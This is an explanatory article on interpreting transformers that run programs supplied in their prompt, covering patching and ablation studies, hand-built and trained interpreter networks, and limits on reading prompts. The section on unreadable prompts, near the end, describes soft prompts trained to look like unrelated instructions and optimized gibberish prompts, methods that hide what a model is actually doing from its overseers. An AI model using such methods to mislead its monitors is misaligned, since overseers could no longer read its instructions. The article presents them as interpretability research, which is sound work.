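# Interpreting neural networks that run programs given in their context

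## Programs in the weights and programs in the prompt

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for each possible continuation. The result depends on the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training sets and that stay the same afterwards, whatever anyone types into the model. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from the inside, how such a network produces its outputs. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by nearly thirty researchers, start from the idea that training yields weights which implement algorithms. But a user can also put a procedure into the prompt, and the model will often carry it out. Take one model and three prompts:

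- "f adds 2; f(5)="
- "f doubles; f(5)="
- "1 gives 3, 4 gives 6, 5 gives"

The right continuations are 7, 10 and 7. The weights are the same each time, so the difference in output must come from the prompt. Researchers call it in-context learning when a model gets better at a task because of information in the prompt, with no change to its weights.

Real models do this, though not perfectly. Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, tested Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model with 494 million weights, on doubling a number and on adding 7 to it. With only the number in the prompt, and so nothing to indicate the task, it scored 0% on both. With sixteen worked examples added, it scored 81% on doubling and 84% on adding 7. Hu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation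 Subspaces*, tested the larger Llama-3-8B-instruct more systematically on prompts like "1 gives 3, 4 gives 6, 5 gives", with constants from 1 to 30 and five examples per prompt. It got 87% right. They chose addition because the final number reveals nothing about the constant. If the task is instead to name the company behind a product, "iPhone 5" alone makes Apple a good guess, so success is weak evidence that the model extracted a rule from the examples.

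### Inside a transformer

These models are all transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. An embedding table turns each token into a vector, which then passes through the layers of the network. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something, and adds the result back, so later layers can use the results of earlier ones. In Llama-3-8B, each vector has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers.

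A layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The feed-forward part transforms the vector at each position separately, and information crosses from one position to another only through attention. The attention part consists of heads that work in parallel (32 per layer in Llama-3-8B, 1,024 in all). Write xᵢ for the residual stream at position i. Leaving out a scaling factor, a head first computes a score for every pair of positions,

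score(i, j) = xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ,

and turns the scores for each i into weightings Aᵢⱼ that add up to one. It then writes to position i the weighted sum

output(i) = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_OV xⱼ.

A mask restricts j to position i itself and the positions before it. Elhage and colleagues call the two halves of the head the QK circuit, which determines which positions the head reads from, and the OV circuit, which determines what it writes when it reads from a given position. To show the separation, they imagine running a transformer that has attention but no feed-forward layers, recording all the weightings A, and then running it again with those weightings frozen. On the second run, the output is a linear function of the tokens.

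W_QK is a weight, fixed by training, whereas A is an activation, which the network computes afresh for every input. This matters for programs in the prompt because training sets the rule for routing information between positions, while the routing itself depends on the text. For example, a hypothetical head might have a QK circuit that matches a function's name with its definition. At the end of "f doubles; f(5)=" it would read from "doubles", and at the end of "f adds 2; f(5)=" it would read from "adds 2", with the same weights. Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it, are a real and much-studied example of routing that depends on the prompt.

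After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at the final position into logits, one score per token in the vocabulary, and a softmax converts the logits into probabilities. To generate text, the model picks a token, appends it to the prompt and runs again. A single run has a fixed number of layers and so a fixed amount of sequential computation. A long answer takes many runs, and each run can use the tokens generated by earlier ones. If "7" is a single token, the model can produce the answer to "f adds 2; f(5)=" in one run, without writing any intermediate steps.

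### Circuits, patching and ablation

Interpretability researchers describe a mechanism by naming a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that they hold responsible for a behaviour. For example, *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (Ye, Jia and Ren, 2025) studies how Gemma-2 9B, a model from Google, answers prompts of the form "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=?". Ordinary arithmetic gives 6, but the rule implied by the examples gives 7. The paper traces the extra +1 to a circuit of three groups of attention heads, which carry it from the examples to the final sum.

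Ye and colleagues found the circuit by a form of activation patching, which replaces an internal value with the value it takes on another input. They ran the model on the shifted sums and on ordinary sums, then copied parts of the ordinary run into the shifted one. If the answer changed from 7 back to 6, the copied part must have helped to carry the +1. A patch rarely flips the answer outright, so they measured how far it moved the gap between the logits for 6 and 7, on a scale where −100% is a complete return to ordinary addition. Patching one of the more influential heads gave −27%.

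Ablation means removing or neutralising a component to see what fails without it. When Ye and colleagues neutralised six heads of their circuit, accuracy on the shifted sums fell from 86% to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Neutralising six heads picked at random changed little. (They did the search itself with only four examples in the prompt, where the model followed the shifted rule just 33% of the time, and the ablation with sixteen.)

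There is more than one way to neutralise a head. Ye and colleagues substituted each head's output from the ordinary-sum run, so their ablation is a patch. Hu and colleagues substituted a head's average output over all the constants. This keeps anything the head contributes regardless of the constant, such as a signal that the answer should be a number, and removes only the information about which constant it is. Doing this to three heads out of 1,024 cut accuracy from 87% to 43%, while random sets of three almost never took it below 86%. Those three heads therefore matter a great deal, but the remaining 43% accuracy suggests that other parts of the model also carry information about the constant.

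Heads may also not be the right units for describing a circuit. Sharkey and colleagues point out that single neurons and single heads often respond to several unrelated things, and that whole layers seem too coarse. A circuit described in terms of heads may therefore be accurate but based on slightly the wrong units.

### The prompt as a program

With this vocabulary the three prompts are easier to describe. Write the model's output as

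f(weights, p, x),

where p is the part of the prompt that fixes the procedure and x is the input to it. (This f is the whole model; the "f" inside the prompts is only a letter that the prompts define.) In "f adds 2; f(5)=" the program p is "f adds 2" and x is 5. In "1 gives 3, 4 gives 6, 5 gives" the program is the two finished pairs, and x is again 5. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, uses nearly the same notation for in-context learning, a fixed predictor that takes a context and a query. On Zhao's account the weights store a general procedure and the activations hold whatever the network has extracted about the current task.

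We call p an in-context program, and we call the part of the network's fixed computation that reads and executes p a learned interpreter. The person analysing the prompt chooses how to split it into p and x; the network receives a single string of tokens, with no mark where the program stops. A learned interpreter need not be a separate module. It may be general enough to assemble a procedure that training never supplied, or it may do little more than use the prompt to select among procedures already in the weights, such as doubling and adding. Zhao's wording, that the prompt "selects or instantiates" one of a family of procedures, allows for both. Which description fits a given model on a given task is an important empirical question.

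The most direct form of in-context program is an instruction or piece of code that states the operation, such as "f doubles". When the prompt gives worked examples instead, the network has to infer the operation, which always requires assumptions. The example "1 gives 3" fits adding 2, tripling, and doubling then adding 1, which would turn 5 into 7, 15 and 11 respectively. Adding the example "4 gives 6" rules out the last two, but not the rule x + 2 + (x − 1)(x − 4), which fits both examples and turns 5 into 11. As Zhao notes, any finite set of examples fits many such rules, and the network has to choose among them using a preference acquired in training.

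The prompt can also hold data to be fitted by a statistical estimate, in which case no simple rule has to match every point exactly. For a line through the origin, the least-squares slope from two points is (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂)/(x₁² + x₂²). For the pairs in the third prompt, the slope is 27/17, so 5 gives about 7.9 instead of 7. The same text, "1 gives 3, 4 gives 6", can mean "add 2" or "fit a line through these" depending on what the interpreter does with it, just as the same characters can be valid code in two programming languages and do different things in each.

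A procedure can be stored in a model's weights or given in its prompt. After measuring Qwen2.5-0.5B with examples in the prompt, Skianis and Likas had stronger language models edit its weights directly, without the usual training, so that it would do the task without examples. In the formula's terms, they wanted new weights such that f(new weights, nothing, x) matches f(old weights, p, x). With Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 as the editor, the small model doubled numbers correctly 99.5% of the time, better than it had with examples, and a typical edit changed about 8,500 of the 494 million weights. Recognising the tasks and adding examples of its own helped the editor. The edited model was also more sensitive to the prompt's format than the original model with examples. Across six tasks, putting the query in a question-and-answer format cut the edited model's accuracy to 13%, while the original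 model with examples kept 89%.

### Olah's analogy, with one more level

Chris Olah's 2022 note *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares mechanistic interpretability to reverse engineering a compiled program. The weights correspond to the program binary, the architecture to the machine that runs it, and the activations to the program's memory. Nobody can understand a network by tabulating what it does on every input, because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their size. Programmers face the same problem with large software and get round it by reading the code, which is a finite description of behaviour on all inputs. The weights are also a finite description, so researchers could understand a network in the same way if they learned to read its weights.

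An in-context program adds a level because the program in the weights has to run it. The nearest counterpart in ordinary software is the Python interpreter, a compiled program that runs scripts other people write. Someone who disassembled the interpreter completely would know how Python adds numbers and calls functions, but not what script a user will run tomorrow, because the script is loaded into memory as data and is not part of the binary.

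| Ordinary software | Olah's analogy | With an in-context program |
|---|---|---|
| Processor or virtual machine | Architecture | Architecture |
| Compiled program | Weights | Weights, which now contain an interpreter |
| Memory | Activations | Activations, including the network's encoding of the script |
| Script | No counterpart | In-context program |

Olah's table matches the word "interpreter" with the architecture, whereas a learned interpreter is one level up, in the weights. The general idea is widespread. The blog post *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* reports the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's version, in which the language model is the interpreter and the context window, the text it can take in at once, is the program.

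Olah's argument still holds when the network runs a program from its context, but it is less useful there. The weights still describe f(weights, p, x) completely, for every p and every x. But they describe how the network would treat any program, so a person who wants to know about one particular run still has to supply the program. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) gives a language model another network's weights as text, without letting it run that network, and calls the task "closer to reading a program than to observing a computation". When a network runs an in-context program, the program that can be read from its weights in this way is the interpreter.

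### Three questions about what a model computes

"Seeing what the model computes" can therefore mean several things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

Which programs the model can run is a question about the weights and every possible p. Testing prompts gives only a sample of the answer, and covering the untested ones would require an account of the interpreter. The answer may be very broad. Hu, Liu and colleagues prove in *In-Context Algorithm Emulation in Fixed-Weight Transformers* that one small transformer with frozen weights can emulate a large class of algorithms, depending on the prompt. Knowing that a network has this ability tells you almost nothing about what it is doing at a given moment.

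*Which program is it running now?* A network can carry out a different procedure from the one specified in its prompt. In the experiment with shifted sums, Gemma-2 9B followed the shifted rule only a third of the time when given four examples. With six heads neutralised, it did ordinary addition throughout, even though all the examples in the prompts followed a different rule. A single correct output does not show which program the model is running either. If it is running "add 2", it would also have answered 11 for x = 9. An output of 7 for x = 5 does not establish this, because a model that had merely memorised that answer would produce it too.

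*What intermediate values does it hold?* Suppose the prompt is "f adds 2; g doubles; g(f(5))=". The natural way to reach the answer, 14, is to compute 7 first, which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. A network could also double 5 to make 10 and then add 4. Since 2(x + 2) and 2x + 4 are equal for every x, comparing inputs with outputs cannot distinguish the two methods. They differ only in the execution trace, the record of one run on one input, which for a network means its activations. Ye and colleagues face the same problem with "3+3=?". They suggest that the early layers of Gemma-2 first compute the ordinary sum, 6, and that later heads raise it to 7. The ablation fits their suggestion, because the model outputs the ordinary sum when those heads are neutralised. It would fit equally well if the network computed 6 only when the +1 was missing. Ruling that out requires finding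 the 6 inside a run that ends in 7.

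## Transformers built or trained to run programs from the prompt

A transformer with fixed weights can be a full interpreter, with instructions, memory and jumps. Researchers have written such weights by hand since 2023, and in 2026 a team produced an interpreter for a small programming language by ordinary training. Hand-written weights show what the architecture allows, and their designers can explain every number in them. Finding out what training produces requires studying trained weights, and researchers still have to work out how those operate.

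### A computer with one instruction

*Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (Giannou, Rajput et al., 2023) specifies the weights of a transformer that runs SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction. SUBLEQ(a, b, c) subtracts the number at address a from the number at address b and stores the result at b. If the result is zero or negative, the program jumps to instruction c. Otherwise it continues to the next one. With unlimited memory, this instruction is enough to compute anything a computer can.

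The input is a matrix whose columns correspond to a language model's tokens. Some columns hold the program, one instruction each, and others hold memory, one integer each. The rest are a scratchpad for calculation. The scratchpad also holds the program counter, which is the address of the next instruction to execute. Every program and memory column includes its own address, which is its column number in binary with −1 in place of 0.

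Suppose there are sixteen columns and the task is to add 2 to 5. SUBLEQ can only subtract, so the program has to subtract −2. Put −2 in column 1, 5 in column 2 and the instruction SUBLEQ(1, 2, 12) in column 8, and set the program counter to 8. One run through the layers then goes like this:

1. An attention head compares the program counter with every column's address. The address of column 8 is (+1, −1, −1, −1), which scores 4 against the counter. Every other address differs in at least one place and scores 2 or less. A sharp softmax turns this margin into almost all of the weighting, and the head copies the instruction into the scratchpad. (The scratchpad column also matches itself, so what arrives is the average of the instruction and the old contents. The feed-forward part then cancels the old contents.)
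2. Two heads do the same with addresses 1 and 2, which brings −2 and 5 into the scratchpad.
3. Feed-forward layers negate −2 by flipping its bits and adding 1, and add the result to 5. In four bits, 1110 becomes 0001 and then 0010, and 0101 + 0010 = 0111, which is 7.
4. A head matches address 2 again, this time in order to write, and 7 replaces 5 in column 2.
5. Feed-forward layers compute a flag, which is 1 if the result is zero or negative and 0 otherwise. They then set the counter to 2·ReLU(p₉ − flag) + 2·ReLU(p₁₂ − (1 − flag)) − 1, where p₉ and p₁₂ are the addresses of columns 9 and 12 and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Since 7 is positive, the flag is 0, the second term vanishes and the counter becomes 9.
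6. Softmax never puts quite all the weighting on one column, so a final layer rounds off the small errors.

The output matrix then becomes the input to the next run, which executes the instruction in column 9. Giannou and colleagues count nine layers for the whole cycle. Longer programs don't need more layers, because each run reuses the same ones.

The matrix W_QK in the fetching head pairs the counter with the addresses and doesn't depend on any particular column, so the same weights can fetch from column 8 on one run and column 9 on the next. This head is an exact version of the hypothetical head that reads from "doubles" in one prompt and "adds 2" in another.

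Giannou and colleagues then generalised the instruction so that, instead of subtracting, the program can call any function from a list, such as matrix multiplication, by its number. With 13 layers in the loop, machines of this kind can approximately invert a matrix or train a small neural network by gradient descent. The interpreter selects functions stored in its weights and combines them into something new by calling them in the order given in the prompt.

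*Loom* (Turkcan, 2026) extends the design to 22 instructions and uses only eight layers. (Turkcan counts ten layers in the original, not nine.) It needs so few because it prepares the inputs so that one subtraction circuit can serve every instruction. For instance, an earlier layer sets the number to be subtracted to −1 to add 1, or to 0 to copy a value. A compiler translates a subset of C into these instructions, and Turkcan used it to run a playable Snake game and a Sudoku solver. The default version has 4.7 million weights, of which 99.9% are zero and the others take only 27 distinct values, which makes them far more regular than the weights of trained networks.

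These machines also run differently from language models. Any column can read from any other, including later ones, and the network overwrites its memory in place. It also feeds a whole matrix of numbers back to its input, whereas a language model feeds back one chosen token. Giannou and colleagues suggest that real models might contain similar subroutines, but they advise caution because their method of constructing weights has nothing in common with training.

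### One transformer, and a prompt for every computable function

In *Ask, and It Shall Be Given*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) prove that a single transformer Γ, of finite size, can compute any computable function φ when given a suitable finite prompt π. The same prompt works for every input x. Γ reads π followed by x, then generates a finite string of tokens that contains φ(x) at a marked place. Γ is the kind of transformer that language models use, which can only append tokens.

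This is a theorem about prompting because of the order of its quantifiers. The same Γ works for every function, and the prompt depends on the function but not on the input. Γ cannot store all the functions, because there are infinitely many of them, and the prompt cannot be a list of answers, because there can be infinitely many inputs. Qiu and colleagues also rule out that the function is computed while converting x into tokens or extracting the answer, because both steps take time proportional to the length of what they convert, which is too little to compute most functions.

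The proof is by construction. The prompt contains a program for an imaginary machine with two endless tapes of 0s and 1s and a reading head on each. Each instruction moves a head one cell, writes a bit, jumps if the bit under a head is 0 (or 1), or halts the machine. The whole construction uses 23 kinds of token.

Γ then generates a log of the program's run. Most instructions add one token to the log, such as "move head A left". A conditional jump adds a token for whether the program took the jump and, if it did, more tokens that count out the distance. The log never lists the contents of the tapes, so when Γ needs the bit under a head, it uses attention to reconstruct that bit from the logged head movements and writes. The generated tokens therefore serve as the machine's memory. Qiu and colleagues note that any construction needs such tokens, because earlier work showed that transformers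 without intermediate tokens cannot even compute parity, which is whether a string contains an odd number of 1s.

Γ needs only on the order of t log t tokens to run a computation that takes a Turing machine t steps. But the theorem assumes attention that picks out the best match exactly, exact arithmetic, and a context that can grow without limit. It also proves only that such a transformer exists. Qiu and colleagues designed Γ, and the proof gives no reason to think that any commercial model contains its weights or that training would find them. What universality implies for interpretability is a separate question, which depends on what can be determined from the weights.

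### Percepta's WebAssembly interpreter

The hand-built system closest to a working language model comes from the company Percepta. *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) describes a seven-layer transformer that interprets WebAssembly, a low-level instruction set into which C programs can compile. The transformer reads the program as tokens. A program that computes 3 + 5 has four instructions: push 3, push 5, add and output. The transformer generates a trace whose lines begin 03, 05 and 08, followed by the output 08 and a halt token. Each instruction takes at most five tokens.

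A transformer that only appends tokens cannot overwrite a memory cell, so it has to find the value most recently stored there. Each head in this model has two-dimensional keys and queries, and two dimensions are enough for an exact lookup. Give the entry for address j the key (2j, −j²), and let the query for address i be (i, 1). The score is

2ij − j² = i² − (i − j)²,

which is largest when j = i. (Tzamos prints the key without the minus sign, but describes the squared term as a penalty, so the sign must be a slip.) Other heads keep running totals, for example of the instruction pointer and the depth of the stack. The two-dimensional keys also permit a geometric shortcut, so that each lookup takes time proportional to the logarithm of the trace's length. Tzamos reports more than 30,000 tokens a second on an ordinary processor and traces millions of steps long.

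Percepta almost certainly compiled these weights rather than training them, so its interpreter belongs with those of Giannou and Turkcan. Accounts differ, partly because the post itself is unclear. Tzamos writes that "the model learns an interpreter" in one sentence and mentions "the compilation machinery we built for generating those weights" in the next. The other evidence points to compilation. Percepta's code repository describes the project as "Compile programs directly into transformer weights". The *MLX Python port of Percepta's transformer-vm*, a translation of the code for another software framework, lists "analytical weight construction" among the parts still to be translated. Tzamos also promises that the transformer will execute any correct compiled program correctly. A designer can guarantee this for constructed weights, but testing a trained network could not support such a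 guarantee.

Others have since put hand-built machines inside existing language models. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) lists two projects, QwenPU and Qwenputer, that compile a processor into Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with about four billion weights. Such a model contains an interpreter whose weights were all chosen by hand, alongside billions of weights learned in training.

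### An interpreter obtained by training

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*, trained a transformer to run programs in MicroPy, a small language they designed for the purpose. MicroPy has procedures, conditionals, recursion and objects with attributes that a program can change. It has no built-in arithmetic, so a program that adds two numbers has to represent them as lists of bits and work through the carries. The network therefore cannot rely on memorized sums.

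The network is a standard language-model transformer with ten layers and 59.5 million weights. Its input contains the definitions of the procedures and expressions, the current values of variables, any changes to objects, and a stack of unfinished work. From this, it generates the next small step of the execution. Every step is either a retrieval, such as looking up the current value of x, or a rewrite, such as replacing IF(e₁, e₂, e₃) with e₂ once e₁ is found to be true. There are only a few types of each, and Xu and colleagues reason that a network that has learned them all can run any program that fits in its context.

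The training data came from random, meaningless programs. One generator samples whole programs from a grammar. These programs seldom produce the more unusual states of the stack, so a second generator starts from a desired state and builds a program that reaches it. A conventional interpreter runs the programs from both generators, and single steps of each run become training examples. Each example showed the network one correct application of a rule, so it did not have to work out the rules of MicroPy from programs and their final answers.

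Long executions would normally overflow the context. Xu and colleagues prevent this with PENCIL, an earlier scheme that erases finished work. A special token marks the start of a sub-computation. When the network has written the result and a closing token, a fixed rule outside the network deletes everything back to the opening token except the result, much as a function's local variables disappear when it returns. The context then only has to be as large as the memory the program needs at any one time, however many steps it takes.

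The human-written test programs copied and flipped bits, added and multiplied binary numbers of two to ten bits, and checked and solved small SAT logic puzzles. Across 252 test cases and about 225,000 steps, the network got every token right. The longest run had 7,552 steps, whereas the training programs had at most 128.

The network made no errors that could build up over a run, and it always outputs its most probable token, so the score would be the same whether the test fed each step the network's own previous output or the correct one. Even at 99.9% accuracy per step, a run of 7,552 steps would almost certainly fail. The sixty-fold increase is in the length of the whole run, and no single step had an input longer than 2,197 tokens, well within the 4,096 used in training. The network generalised to new programs and to long chains of steps, but Xu and colleagues did not test it on inputs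 longer than those it had trained on.

They acknowledge other limits. The results come from one training run on data from one source, and they did not test the network on kinds of execution that the generators never produce. The network needs the exact format it was trained on, and its vocabulary has a fixed set of names for objects and attributes. They did not test established languages such as Python, and they do not claim that the network would be correct on runs of arbitrary length. The term "universal computer" therefore describes the language, which can express any computation, more than the network, which has run six kinds of program within a fixed window.

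*Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs*, by Hou and colleagues, had already broken computations into small uniform steps in 2024, using the steps of a Turing machine. According to Turkcan, it constructs programs that simulate any Turing machine in RASP, a language designed to correspond to the operations of a transformer. Xu and colleagues apply the same principle to a programming language instead, and train one network for all the tasks.

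### Training on the output of unseen programs

The MicroPy network is given the program it has to run. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) trained transformers and other networks on a harder problem. A random program runs on a universal Turing machine, and the network receives only the output and has to predict each symbol from the ones before it. The context therefore specifies the program through data, as with "1 gives 3, 4 gives 6", instead of code.

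There is an ideal solution to this problem, called Solomonoff induction. It considers every program p whose output begins with the symbols x seen so far, and gives each a weight according to its length ℓ(p) in bits:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)).

A program ten bits longer than another gets about a thousandth of the weight. The prediction for the next symbol is the weighted average of the predictions of all programs whose output matches the symbols so far. No computer can compute this exactly, because there are infinitely many programs and some never halt, so Grau-Moya and colleagues capped the programs' length, running time and output. They prove that a network trained on enough data from these programs would converge to the capped version of the ideal predictor if the network can represent it and training finds the right weights, though they call these assumptions unrealistic.

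Larger networks did better in the experiments, and large transformers trained on this data transferred some of what they had learned to other prediction tasks. The clearest comparison used simpler sources, in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend on a varying number of recent symbols. The largest transformer matched the optimal predictor for these sources, which is known and practical to run.

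Unlike the MicroPy interpreter, a network that approached the ideal would average over many candidate programs, and it might not be running any single program. However, the match with the optimal predictor concerns only the predictions. A network could produce the same probabilities without representing any of the candidates separately.

### Many tokens or one forward pass

All the interpreters above that execute an explicit program do so over many runs of the network. Giannou's machine passes a matrix from one run to the next, while the Percepta and MicroPy transformers pass text. Each MicroPy step starts from a fresh prompt, so the text must contain the complete state, and a person can read the value of a variable after 500 steps directly from it. Percepta's trace is a little less transparent because, as Tzamos points out, later steps can look up values computed inside the layers at earlier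 positions, as well as the tokens themselves.

A single forward pass has no such record, and the number of layers limits how many steps can run in sequence. Giannou's design uses nine layers per SUBLEQ instruction, so the 32 layers of Llama-3-8B would have room for three instructions. To run a loop that repeats a thousand times, a model would have to spread the work over many tokens or use another method.

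Liu and colleagues showed in 2022 (as discussed by Giannou and colleagues) that shallow transformers can reproduce the behaviour of some simple machines exactly, in fewer layers than the machine takes steps, and that ordinary training can find these shortcuts. If such shortcuts existed for every machine, several widely believed conjectures in complexity theory would be false. A network's depth limits how many steps it can take in sequence, but with a shortcut it may need fewer steps than the program as written. With the earlier prompt "f adds 2; g doubles; g(f(5))=", an interpreter that writes out its state has to output the intermediate 7, whereas a network that answers in one pass could skip it.

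A written trace also doesn't show how the network produces each line. MicroPy requires the value of x from the most recent stack frame, but several frames may contain an x, so an attention head that matched only the name would sometimes fetch the wrong value. The trained network evidently fetches the right one, and it might do so by something like Giannou's address matching or in some way nobody has thought of.

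As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a reverse-engineering of the MicroPy network or of Grau-Moya's. Xu and colleagues evaluate their network's outputs but do not analyse its weights. Methods exist for recovering programs from trained transformers. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) proves that, under a simplifying assumption, one can convert the weights of a transformer like GPT-2 into an equivalent program in a variant of RASP. The initial program is exponentially large in the network's size, so the method must then simplify it. The method applies to networks that mark each position with a fixed vector, whereas the MicroPy network encodes positions by rotating its queries and keys. Xu and colleagues have promised to release the trained weights, the data generator and the test programs. Anyone trying to reverse-engineer the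 network would then have a trained interpreter whose correct behaviour is known at every step.

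## What the weights can and cannot settle

A short argument sets a limit on what anyone can learn from the weights of a network that runs in-context programs:

1. The same weights run different programs when the prompts differ.
2. A description drawn from the weights alone is the same for every prompt.
3. So nobody can tell from that description which program the network is running.

The logic is sound, but the conclusion is weaker than it may look. Its importance depends on how many programs the network can run and whether a person can work out the program by reading the prompt.

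### What a description of the weights contains

Atkinson (2024), in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, points out that a network's weights and architecture fully specify its behaviour on all inputs. This doesn't conflict with the argument, because a person still has to supply the program, as with the Python interpreter.

The argument also doesn't apply to procedures that training put into the weights, since no prompt has to supply them. Weights can reveal a good deal in such cases. According to Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Takehi and colleagues gave the language model GPT-6 Astra the weights of four small game-playing networks as text, and it named all four games. Kundu tried the same with Claude Opus 5.5 on four networks trained to play Atari games, and it identified three of the games, with 14 correct answers in 20 attempts.

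Kundu also gave Claude the middle layers of three small language models. In all 15 attempts, Claude found the attention head that copies earlier text but said the model had been trained on English, although two of the three had been trained on Python code and romanised Japanese. Astra had correctly named the language in all six attempts on similar networks, so Claude's failure doesn't show that the information was missing. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* found that Claude similarly mixed accurate reading with guesswork. When an image classifier's outputs were reordered, Claude still separated the vehicles from the animals, but it named the classes in the dataset's usual order and got them wrong.

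### How many programs there are to choose from

A trained model might have only a small set of routines, such as doubling, adding a constant and translating into French. Researchers could then hope to find them all in the weights. The weights alone still wouldn't show which routine is active, but picking one out of twenty takes fewer than five bits of information, and a researcher who located the signal that selects the routine could read it directly. If the set is open-ended, researchers can't list every routine, and they have to recover the program from the prompt or the activations.

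Some networks can run a wider range of programs than others. The trained MicroPy interpreter can run a wide range, but every program it runs breaks down into the same few types of step. A finite account of its weights could therefore cover every step without listing the programs, much as a manual for a programming language does.

The evidence on large language models is harder to interpret. Llama-3 can add any constant from 1 to 30 when given examples, but it could be selecting one of thirty routines or running a single routine with an adjustable number. Both would produce the same outputs, so telling them apart requires examining the mechanism.

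### When a person cannot read the prompt

One could also object that the conclusion matters little. The weights fix how the network interprets every prompt, so the interpreter and the prompt together determine the computation. Someone who knows Python can learn what a script does by reading it, without inspecting the computer's memory, and anyone can read "f doubles" in the same way.

In principle, a complete account of the interpreter would be enough. Nobody has one for a large language model, so people read the prompt themselves and assume that the model interprets it the same way. This assumption fails for several kinds of prompt.

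The simplest case is a set of examples that fits more than one rule, as "1 gives 3" does. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024) uses prompts in which the rule might be to add the same token twice or to double the number of tokens. Turning "a a" into "a a a a" fits both, but three tokens become five under the first rule and six under the second. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) compared ambiguous examples with ones that identify the rule, in sets of two, four or eight. Models did better with the identifying examples, and the gap generally grew with the number of examples.

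Researchers can measure which rule a model prefers when the examples in a prompt fit more than one. Suppose every positive review in a prompt is about a film and every negative one is about a restaurant, so the labels could track either sentiment or subject. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) gave models prompts like this, then tested them on cases where the two rules disagree, such as positive restaurant reviews. The models tended to favour one feature over the other. Such a test can show which of two rules a model is following, but the researcher has to think of both rules first.

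#### Trained vectors

A soft prompt is harder to read because it is a list of vectors rather than words. These vectors take the place of token embeddings at the input, and training adjusts them while the model's weights stay fixed. An obvious way to read a soft prompt is to replace each vector with the token whose embedding is closest to it.

Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) showed how badly this can go wrong in *Prompt Waywardness*. They trained soft prompts for GPT-2 Large (774 million weights) on five classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. The training also pulled the prompt vectors towards the embeddings of an unrelated text. They used 62 such texts, including 32 instructions for other tasks and 30 random sentences.

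On one set of film reviews, soft prompts trained without this pull scored 92.4%, and those trained with it scored 91.9%. The tokens nearest to the second group had an overlap score of 98% with the irrelevant text. Someone reading such a prompt could see an instruction to write a question while the model was classifying reviews. Results were similar on three other tasks, with overlap of at least 94% and a relative accuracy loss of at most 2%. On TREC, in which the model sorts questions by the type of answer they need, overlap was lower, at 86%, and the loss was higher, at 2.3%.

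The experiment discredits one method of reading soft prompts, and Khashabi and colleagues trained their vectors specifically to produce misleading readings under that method. Other methods do better. In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B to translate soft prompts into English, then gave the translations to the original model as ordinary prompts. On a measure of overlap with the correct answers, the model scored 0.22 with the translations and 0.70 with the soft prompts, so the translations kept about 32% of the performance. Translations from an earlier method kept 13%.

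The translator doesn't account for the whole shortfall. On the training tasks, even the original human-written instructions scored only about 0.2, so the soft prompts must contain a lot that an ordinary task description leaves out. Kongsomjit and colleagues acknowledge that their translator learned to state what the task is and had no training data on how to solve it. Keeping the context in which a soft prompt was trained may also help. In a small arithmetic experiment, *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) found that a model could reliably describe a soft prompt when the question kept that context, but not when asked about the soft prompt in isolation.

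#### Nonsense and irrelevant text

Ordinary tokens can be just as opaque. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed and McCabe (2023) used optimization to find unintelligible strings that have much the same effect on a model as a given natural prompt. For example, the string "Produ bundcules cation of stars efect" makes several models more likely to explain how stars form than a plain question does.

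These strings can work on more than one model. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, used two models to search for garbled versions of short texts about invented things, then asked five other models questions about the texts. The five averaged 98% on the original texts and 80% on the garbled versions. They averaged 54% when the researchers merely shuffled the words and inserted exclamation marks, so the search preserved more of the texts' content than shuffling did.

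People can make some sense of such strings. In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) found that they could remove roughly 20% of the tokens without changing the model's continuation, and that the last token often leads naturally into the continuation. The researchers could also identify the more influential tokens fairly well, but they did so with the model's continuation in front of them, which is much easier than predicting the continuation from the string.

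A readable prompt can also mislead. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for prompts in normal English that were unrelated to the task. For mathematics, they rejected any prompt containing words like "number" or "calculate". Across seven benchmarks, Qwen3.5-27B averaged 73.2% with the prompts they found and 68.0% with prompts from an optimizer that knew the task. Other irrelevant prompts made models favour even numbers as answers. The accuracy gains may come partly from the length or format of the answers, since the same model's score on school mathematics problems ranged from 47% to 83% across the ordinary prompts alone. Even if so, nobody could have predicted the effect by reading the prompts.

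#### Text the model wrote

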